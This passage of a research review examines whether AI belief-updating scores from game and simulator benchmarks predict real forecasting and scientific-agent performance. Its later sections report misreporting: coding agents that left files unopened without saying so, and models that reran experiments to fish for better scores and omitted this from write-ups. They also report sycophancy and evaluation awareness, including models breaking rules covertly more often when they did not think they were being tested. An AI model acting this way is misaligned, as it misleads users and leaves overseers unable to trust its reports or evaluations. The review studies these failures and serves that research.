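The most direct way to test whether rankings transfer is to score the same language models in both settings. In 2026, two research groups did this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations settle land, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. The game is far more complicated than two bags of balls, but researchers still control the generating process. They can look up facts that the models never see, and restart a saved game to find out what else might have happened. Both groups then compared the models' Freeciv scores with their results on questions about real events.

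### CivWorldBench

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, tested eleven models on 475 game worlds, with four decision points in each. At each point, the model reads reports on the game at three moments, along with a summary of what happened in between. It then does three kinds of task:

- In forecasting, it predicts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury and gives probabilities for events such as the capture of a city.
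- In belief inference, it ranks civilisations on hidden traits such as aggression, and works out hidden rules such as how often disasters strike.
- In intervention, it learns that someone has edited the saved game, for example by destroying cities, and forecasts again.

The researchers recorded the hidden traits and rules, so they could score beliefs about them directly. Several traits barely affected behaviour in the original game, so the researchers changed its code to strengthen those effects.

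The scores can be compared with three reference lines. The floor mostly represents simple methods, such as guessing or extending recent trends. The ceiling estimates how well a forecaster could do if it knew the full state of the game but not its future random events. Between them is an "expert", GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual about the game, calculation tools and the same reports as the other models. The composite score combines all the tasks, with 0 for the floor and 100 for the ceiling. The table shows five of the models. Its last four columns come from the main setting, in which models see reports on every civilisation.

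| Model | Composite score | Forecasting quantities, % of ceiling | Ranking traits, % correct | Identifying rules, % correct | Direction of an edit's effect, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 48 | 54 | 48 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 39 | 56 | 50 | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 19 | 53 | 50 | 44 | 57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −4 | 4 | 50 | 43 | 57 |
| Expert | 51 | 55 | 56 | 70 | 76 |
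| Simple method | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities but no better than chance at ranking traits, so rankings did not carry over reliably even between tasks in the same game. The trait task is hard, since even a statistical method with extra data on each civilisation's behaviour got only 59% right. The rules are much easier to discover, and a similar method got 93% right. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 50% of the rules by itself and 70% as the expert. Much of its original error may therefore have come from not knowing how the game works, though the expert also had tools and more steps to reason.

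The intervention task comes closest to measuring an update. Li and colleagues compared the change in a model's forecast with the change in the game:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted changes) / (total size of the actual changes)

If an edit destroys a city and lowers a population by 100, and the model predicts a fall of 250, the error is 150 and the score is −0.5. A model that ignored every edit would score 0, yet all eleven models scored below 0 in the main setting. Ten predicted the direction of the change better than chance but often got its size badly wrong. They also changed their forecasts about as much after placebo edits as after real ones. A placebo edit might raise a civilisation's aggression by 3 points instead of 90. People in laboratory experiments and Llama at poker also responded too little to the strength of evidence.

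### Four to six models

Li and colleagues compared the composite score with four leaderboards for real forecasting. Two come from ForecastBench. The others are FutureEval, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, and Prophet Arena, which uses questions from prediction markets. The intervals in the table were calculated for this report with a standard approximation, which is rough for so few models.

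| Leaderboard | Models | Correlation with composite score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | −0.56 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary | 5 | 0.93 | 0.27 to 1.00 |
| FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.45 to 1.00 |
| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | −0.07 to 0.98 |

These comparisons had only four to six models each, because few of the models appeared on each leaderboard. Even with eleven models, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.95. A test that pooled the leaderboards gave a correlation of 0.73 with a p-value of 0.009, so the positive relationship is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

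A larger problem is that better models tend to do better at everything. Suppose game scores and real forecasting scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and nothing else in common. They will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, with each other. Researchers can adjust for this with a partial correlation, where s is the game score, f the real forecasting score and c general capability:

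partial correlation = (r_sf − r_sc × r_fc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_fc²))

In this example it is zero.

Li and colleagues argue that their composite measures forecasting ability in particular, because it correlates more strongly with the leaderboards than with a general-capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (0.76). But the 0.76 comes from all eleven models, and the other correlations come from smaller groups. For the five FutureEval models, we calculate from the published scores that the composite's correlation with the general index is 0.95. The index also predicts FutureEval scores better than the composite does, with a correlation of 0.99. After controlling for the index, the partial correlation between the composite and FutureEval is about 0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with only five models. In the researchers' own comparison, the general index predicted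 three of the four leaderboards better than the composite did, and the fourth comparison included only three models.

Li and colleagues also argue that scores on the belief tasks barely correlate with the general index (0.07 for traits and 0.15 for rules). This suggests that the belief tasks measure something else, but it doesn't show that real forecasting requires it, since random numbers would also correlate weakly with the index. The paper doesn't report how the belief tasks alone relate to the leaderboards. For the five FutureEval models, the paper's published scores on these tasks correlate with the leaderboard at about 0.57 for traits and 0.53 for rules, with intervals from roughly −0.65 to 0.97. The correlation for forecasting quantities in the game is 0.96. The composite may therefore predict real forecasting mainly because it includes forecasting in the game.

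A correlation that comes entirely from general capability can help a buyer choose between models, but a general capability index would help at least as much. A developer who hopes to improve forecasts by improving how models update their beliefs needs evidence of a more specific link between the two.

### A thousand replays

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the first version of a similar test, covered more models but found a weaker relationship. Across 30 models, scores on yes-or-no questions about the game Freeciv correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's questions from real datasets, and at 0.48 with a general-capability index. Each question's outcome came from a single continuation of the game. The ranking also depended on the type of question. Among nine selected models, GPT-5.1 did best on yes-or-no questions and o3 did best on questions about quantities.

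In a larger version from November, *ForecastBench-Sim: Forecasting Simulated Worlds*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on a city simulator, an epidemic simulator and the game Freeciv. They replayed each saved world 1,000 times with different random events. If a city falls in 300 replays, its chance of falling is about 30%, and a forecast of 50% has an excess Brier score of (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. The replays start from the world's full state, but the models get only a report, so even a perfect reasoner might not achieve an excess score of zero.

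Overall scores had a correlation of 0.86 with general capability. The table compares them with three leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Correlation | After adjusting for general capability |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

All three adjusted correlations have 95% intervals that include zero. The first two could reflect a forecasting skill beyond general capability, but the third does not support one, and nobody has explained why ForecastBench differs.

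One task measured updating more directly. Models forecast an event in Freeciv, learned a true fact about the next thirty turns, such as that a civilisation had lost at least three cities, and forecast again. The replays in which the fact held gave the correct new probability. When that differed from the old one by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change, and learning the fact did not make the average forecast more accurate. Only seven of the 24 models improved. The models had no general tendency to move too far or too little, since the errors varied between groups of questions.

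The models' upper estimates were also too low in both simulated and real data. If a model gives an outcome a 25% chance of exceeding some number, outcomes should exceed that number about a quarter of the time. In Freeciv, 150 turns ahead, they did so 56% of the time. In historical records of American measles cases, 20 weeks ahead, they did so 82% of the time, and all 28 models tested made the error. The error went in the same direction in both settings, but it is an error in forecasting rather than updating. Quantities in Freeciv and measles outbreaks can both grow quickly, so the models may specifically underestimate growth. Lee and colleagues have not tested whether training in simulated worlds corrects the error on real data.

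They also set models to their lowest reasoning level where they could. Reasoning changed results so much in ProteinWorld that these scores may be a poor guide to how agents perform when they reason at length.

### Looking beyond general capability

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) shows how to check whether a benchmark measures anything beyond general capability. Gevers and Daelemans scored 23 models from six families on four popular commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as tracking a character's false beliefs or recognising sarcasm. They then calculated correlations between these scores, adjusting for each model's size, family and scores on three tests of other abilities.

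They also trained a simple statistical formula on five families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. One version used only size and the three other tests, and another added the commonsense scores. If commonsense benchmarks measure a reusable skill, the second version should predict better for a family it wasn't trained on.

It did so consistently for false beliefs, for judging whether physical events are plausible, and for recognising what a sentence presupposes. For three tasks the gain depended on the measure, and for sarcasm and emotional inference there was little or none. Tests of social reasoning were not especially good at predicting performance on social tasks. Removing or rewriting flawed benchmark questions did not improve prediction. Some of the eight tasks had fewer than a hundred questions, and all eight were themselves tests, so the results provide little evidence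 about practical use.

Researchers could do the same for belief updating by testing whether adding toy scores to a general index improves predictions of how an unseen family of models revises its forecasts. The toy scores would have to vary between models, which rules out tests where every model scores near the maximum. Neither Freeciv benchmark made this comparison, and four to six models would have been too few.

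### Revising forecasts after news

In real forecasting nobody knows the correct posterior, so Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' updates with people's. They took 203 questions from Metaculus, where the public forecasts future events, and matched them with 1,613 news items. A model gave one probability without the news and one with it, and the researchers compared the difference with the change in the crowd's forecast.

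The models tended to change their forecasts too little. They agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same in at most 35% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement rose to as much as 49% when the researchers asked only for the direction. As in Freeciv, the direction of a change was easier to get right than its size. Showing the models all the news since the question opened, instead of one item, didn't reliably help.

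These results are weak evidence about current systems because the largest model had only eight billion parameters. The crowd is also an imperfect standard because it had seen everything that happened between the two dates, while the model usually saw one headline. A smaller change by the model may therefore have been reasonable. Models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which hides small revisions such as a move from 52% to 55%.

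*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents based on larger models a date in the past and hid all evidence from after it. The main comparison used 120 of the benchmark's 345 questions, whose answers are now known, and left out those that a model might have learned about in training. The agents chose the right answer 59% of the time without searching, 69% with a search tool, and 75% when they could search for evidence up to the day before the answer became known.

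Some agents also had to draw a graph of the causes behind the event. Agents that searched and drew a graph found about twice as many of the events that later proved important as agents that only drew a graph. But they were right only 64% of the time, less often than agents that only searched. Chi and colleagues conclude that agents can find relevant evidence and still fail to turn it into calibrated probabilities. Their main results don't show exactly where the failure occurs, because an agent with a good list of events may have misjudged their strength, missed a contrary cause or started from a poor prior.

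Following events over months is even harder for agents. *FutureSim* replayed news from January to March 2026 in order while agents forecast what would happen next. The best agent was right 25% of the time, and many were worse calibrated than a method that always gave the same probability.

### Writing the belief down

A forecasting agent that reads dozens of web pages may lose track of what it has learned. To address this, Kevin Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026) writes down a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions at each step. Murphy compared it with the same agent without this record on about 400 ForecastBench questions. The score is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score), so always answering 50% earns 50.

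| Model | Score without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

The record helped both Gemini models, mainly on prediction-market questions, but did not help GPT-5.4. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, an earlier version of the work, also reported that how much each part of the system helped depended on the model and on whether it saw a crowd's forecast. With the record, the Gemini models' answers on market questions also varied much less between runs. Murphy can't tell whether the Gemini models weighed evidence better or searched better. In a smaller test, deleting the earlier search results and keeping only the latest record and result did no detectable harm.

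Murphy also replaced the model's own updates with Bayes' rule. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical it would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. A program used the ratio of the two ratings as a likelihood ratio:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + α × sum of the log likelihood ratios

On 80 questions, the best version of Bayes' rule scored 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the starting probabilities and 70.4 for the model's own updates. Murphy chose α using the same questions, which should have favoured Bayes' rule. The formula worked best at α = 0.35, which gives each search result about a third of its full weight. Winkler and Murphy (a different Murphy) would have expected this in 1973, since search results often repeat one another. The ratings are also crude substitutes for likelihoods.

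### Good forecasts without good updating

AI forecasts have improved quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in a Metaculus tournament. Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported that their lead was only 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The professionals had won by a similarly small margin in the spring, when Metaculus scored 173 AI systems on 297 questions. In a July 2026 report that Lee and colleagues cite, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the institute runs.

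A system can reach this level without updating well. Suppose one forecaster knows a subject and starts at 80%, while another knows little and starts at 20%. Both then see news that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The first ignores it and stays at 80%, while the second correctly moves to 50%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.25, so the forecaster who ignored the evidence looks much better.

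The Freeciv task with revealed facts shows how much starting beliefs can matter. After learning the fact, the models had an average excess Brier score of 0.119. Someone who knew the correct probability before the fact was revealed, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015, better than every model. A developer who looked only at the final forecasts would mostly be measuring how well each model understood the game beforehand.

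On some real questions, a system can also use a forecast that other people have already updated. The leading ForecastBench agents in Murphy's comparison received the current market price for questions from prediction markets. A simple program that repeated the price did about as well on those questions, and none of the agents he tested beat it by a statistically significant margin.

Even a record of an agent's beliefs can be hard to interpret. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50%, fell to 5% after its first search and jumped to 65% when it read about the US president's order to rename the gulf. It stayed at 65% through several more searches, then dropped to 28% as it submitted its answer. No new search result caused the drop. The agent had put together two earlier clues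 that the site's maps were fixed images that someone would have to edit by hand. The site did not display the name in time. The four other runs missed this, and the average forecast across all five was 57%. The 28% forecast would score well on a leaderboard, but the score would not show that the agent had the decisive evidence for some time before using it.

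## How AI agents handle evidence in open-ended work

Toy environments rarely reveal a delay like the one in Murphy's example, because the experimenter asks for a new probability after every ball or test result. An agent working alone on a chemistry problem or a failing program gets no such reminder, so it has to collect the evidence, interpret it and notice for itself that a belief needs to change.

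### Unknown ions and hidden circuits

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran language model agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In four domains, the agent mainly had to carry out a procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. In a fifth, it had to plan the synthesis of a molecule within a budget. In the other three, it had to test hypotheses to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents in a simulated laboratory, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or reconstruct a hidden network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

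The researchers knew the right answers to these last three kinds of problem but did not calculate what an agent should have believed along the way. They studied the agents' written reasoning instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a sample of transcripts, or traces, and labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and so on. It then linked steps, for example from a result to the judgement it informed. A result that informed nothing counted as ignored evidence.

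Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. In 71% of traces, they never revised a hypothesis. The table shows the percentage of each model's traces that contained each pattern.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
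| Belief revised after a refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 |

In one failure, Claude proposed that an unknown molecule was a particular isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximate. But the number of hydrogens follows from the structure itself, so that was a weak reason to dismiss the mismatch.

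### How much the traces can tell us

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored, so longer traces are more likely to count. An agent that used each result 90% of the time would still leave at least one unused in 69% of traces with eleven results. This may be why Claude, which performed best and tended to make more tool calls, appears to ignore evidence more often than gpt-oss-120b.

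The coding rules also count every tool output as evidence, even when it comes from a routine step such as copying a file. That could help explain why the rate was higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in those that required testing hypotheses (60%).

The 26% has a similar problem, because it includes traces in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis. An agent that guesses correctly at the start has no reason to revise. The traces in which Claude revised after a refutation outnumber those in which it left a contradiction unresolved, which is more encouraging than the 26%. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent. Its text gives revision rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but a table gives 41% and 21%. Only the table's rates are consistent with the overall 26%.

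Three experts reviewed Claude's labels for 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. But reviewing existing labels is a good way to find wrong links and a weaker way to find missing ones, and ignored evidence is by definition a missing link. Claude also had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of.

Even perfect coding would capture only what an agent wrote, which may omit results it used and include results that didn't influence it. In the strategy games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, estimates from the models' internal activity were usually more accurate than the beliefs the models stated. The software also cut earlier tool outputs to 100 characters when a conversation outgrew the model's memory, so some evidence may have been lost before the agent could use it.

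In one experiment that doesn't depend on reading the traces, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through earlier attempts at problems that agents solved 20% to 80% of the time. When agents took over near the end of a failed attempt, their success rate fell to 12% or less in the ion and spectroscopy domains. This suggests that agents have trouble abandoning a mistaken line of thought. In the ion task, though, the failed attempt might already have used up much of the limited sample.

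The choice of models limits the conclusions too. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and gpt-oss-120b produced badly formatted responses in 41% of its traces. The exact rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, although newer agents have related problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents backtracked poorly from dead ends, which was one of five recurring failures, and all five reappeared with a second model and different software.

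### Agents that have to record their beliefs

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model, known as a scaffold, won't fix these failures. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. But the analysis measured task success, not belief revision. Its results also depend on the researchers' choice of three models of very different ability and two simple scaffolds that differ mainly in how the model requests a tool. Neither scaffold made the agent keep track of its hypotheses.

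*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which an agent registers each hypothesis with a probability. The agent can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving a reason. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above, and refuted only at 20% or below.

The protocol was tested on questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours, and why. A GPT-5.5 agent that made and revised plans, but had no protocol, spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. With the protocol, the same model followed evidence with a belief update 78% of the time. Its confidence in one hypothesis about a family of minerals rose from 45% to 83% after two tests, while its confidence in another hypothesis fell from 50% to 14%.

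Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted updates. The protocol's tool prompts the agent for a new probability whenever it attaches evidence, and the researchers counted those tool calls as updates. For the planning agent, they had to look for updates in free text. Each condition also had only three runs, and the researchers didn't measure whether the protocol led to better answers. The agent judged its own evidence, and every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough.

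Better evidence that such records can improve results comes from a study using problems based on invented physical laws. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents maintained several competing causal models, chose experiments for which the models predicted different results, and recorded each prediction before seeing the result. Any revised model then had to fit all the earlier results as well as the latest one. GPT-5.5 solved 56% of the problems on its first attempt with this method and 7% without it. The method does much more than keep records, so the gain could come from better experiments or from the checks against earlier results. Still, changing the scaffold greatly improved the performance of a fixed model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaffolds hardly matter.

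### Unable to update, or never starting

These results distinguish two failures that can lead to the same behavior. Suppose a coding agent is 80% sure that a bug is in the payment module. It then reads a log that is sixteen times as likely if the bug is somewhere else, so its belief should fall to 20%. The agent might keep editing the payment module because it can't work this out, or it might do so even though it would answer "20%" if asked.

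A toy test in which the agent is told to give a posterior detects only the first failure. An agent that weighs evidence perfectly when asked has a weight of 1 on the test, but if it updates on only one piece of evidence in four in real use, its average weight there is 0.25. An agent could therefore score nearly perfectly on ProteinWorld with reasoning or code and still ignore most of the evidence it meets in real use.

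The protocol addresses the second failure by posing a question about every result, but it fails when the agent doesn't use it. In one of three runs with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

To distinguish an agent's failure to start updating from a failure to update correctly, researchers could copy its run at several points and ask only the copies for a probability. If a copy gives a sensible new probability while the original carries on as before, the agent can update but didn't do so without being asked. If the copy's answer is also wrong, training on toy problems might be worth trying.

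### When the report doesn't match the evidence

An agent can also recognise what its evidence means and report something else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of tests by the research group Epoch AI, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a method for training language models, with 3,000 GPU hours each. They aimed to match a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't help.

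Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. This can make a useless method look good, because the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true value. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all.

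The transcripts suggest that the models understood the evidence fairly well but reported it poorly. A researcher who read only the write-ups would conclude that the models had badly overinterpreted noise. More practice with Bayes' rule wouldn't fix the reporting. Owen and Bye can't tell to what extent the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

A newer model, Fable 5.1, appeared to remember the human technique from its training data. It tried to implement the technique but gave up after several negative experiments. When a method is known to work, a few failures are more likely to mean a faulty implementation than a bad idea, so Fable 5.1 may have reacted too strongly to the evidence. Current models also differ widely in how they interpret noisy experiments. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found this when agents competed to train a small language model in as few steps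 as possible. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better in this contest than the other models.

Agents don't always look at all the evidence. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of runs, the agent didn't open all the files it was supposed to review, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. When agents left files unopened without saying so, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they covered every file. A toy task can't test for this if all the evidence is already in the prompt.

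### Insistent users, long conversations and doubtful sources

In real use, users also argue with the model. A user's objection is evidence, and its strength depends on how often such users are right. If a model is 90% sure of an answer and a user who is right three times out of four disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 75% and it should keep its answer. Its confidence should not fall further if the user merely repeats the objection. Sycophancy is the tendency to give way more than the evidence warrants in order to agree with the user.

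*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases, made up of 44% where a right answer replaced a wrong one and 15% where the reverse happened (figures rounded). Counting changed answers therefore isn't enough to measure sycophancy, since many of the changes were improvements. A model that has learned to defer to users could still do well on a toy task with coloured balls, because no user offers an opinion in it.

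In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess at a solution early and then rely on it too heavily when later messages contradicted it. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main cause.

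Agents on long projects have to handle evidence over hours or days. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four research projects attempted with a chain of six agents. Three of the projects failed, and the paper lists loss of memory and context over long tasks as one of six recurring causes of trouble. More experience doesn't necessarily help. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played a complex game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from earlier attempts.

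In the bag experiments, the color of a drawn ball is certain, but a web page may be wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models documents containing false answers to questions on topics such as drug doses. The models abandoned their own correct answers for the false ones more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was more implausible or when they had been more confident in their own answer. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule suggests, but the models trusted the documents too much for this set of questions. Whether they would trust real search results too much depends on how often those results are wrong.

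These three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models. The reasons to expect a gap between toy tasks and real use still apply, because a standard toy task doesn't include a user the model might try to please or a source it might have reason to doubt.

### Patients as intermediaries

A person often supplies the evidence and acts on the conclusion. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any sources they liked.

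| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | no worse than chatbot users | no worse than chatbot users |

The chatbots did well when they received the full description, but people often left out important details and didn't always adopt a correct suggestion. Neither failure is an updating error by the model. A chatbot can reach the right belief given the symptoms people report and still be wrong about the patient, though a better chatbot might ask for the missing details.

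Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, and the simulations didn't predict the failures they had seen with people. Toy environments that add a simulated user for realism may have the same problem. The simulated travellers in Qiu and colleagues' flight-booking task, for instance, always choose the flight that suits them best and never forget to mention a preference.

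### Models that recognise a test

A model may also perform differently in a toy environment than in real use because it can tell which one it is in. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Problems about bags of balls and fictional proteins should be much easier to recognise as tests than most of these examples, since hardly anyone asks an assistant about them for practical reasons.

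AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were in a test. The models covertly broke rules less often when the thought was added and more often when it was removed.

Neither experiment measured probability judgements, so the effect on belief reports is unknown. A model might plausibly apply Bayes' rule carefully to anything that looks like a textbook exercise but reason more loosely when it reads an error log. This would raise its scores in toy environments without any intention to deceive. Researchers could look for such a difference by changing the cover story while keeping the probabilities the same, but they would still need to find out whether the model was reacting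 to a suspicion that it was being tested or just to the subject matter.

The most direct evidence would come from agents in ordinary use, but hardly any data on how they update their beliefs is public. The large studies that Anthropic and OpenAI have published on chatbot use sort conversations by subject and purpose, and don't measure whether a model's beliefs moved by the right amount. Software repair would be a good place to start collecting this data, because the true cause of a bug is usually found. A company could record which causes its agent suspected before and after reading each log, then score those beliefs once someone had fixed the bug.
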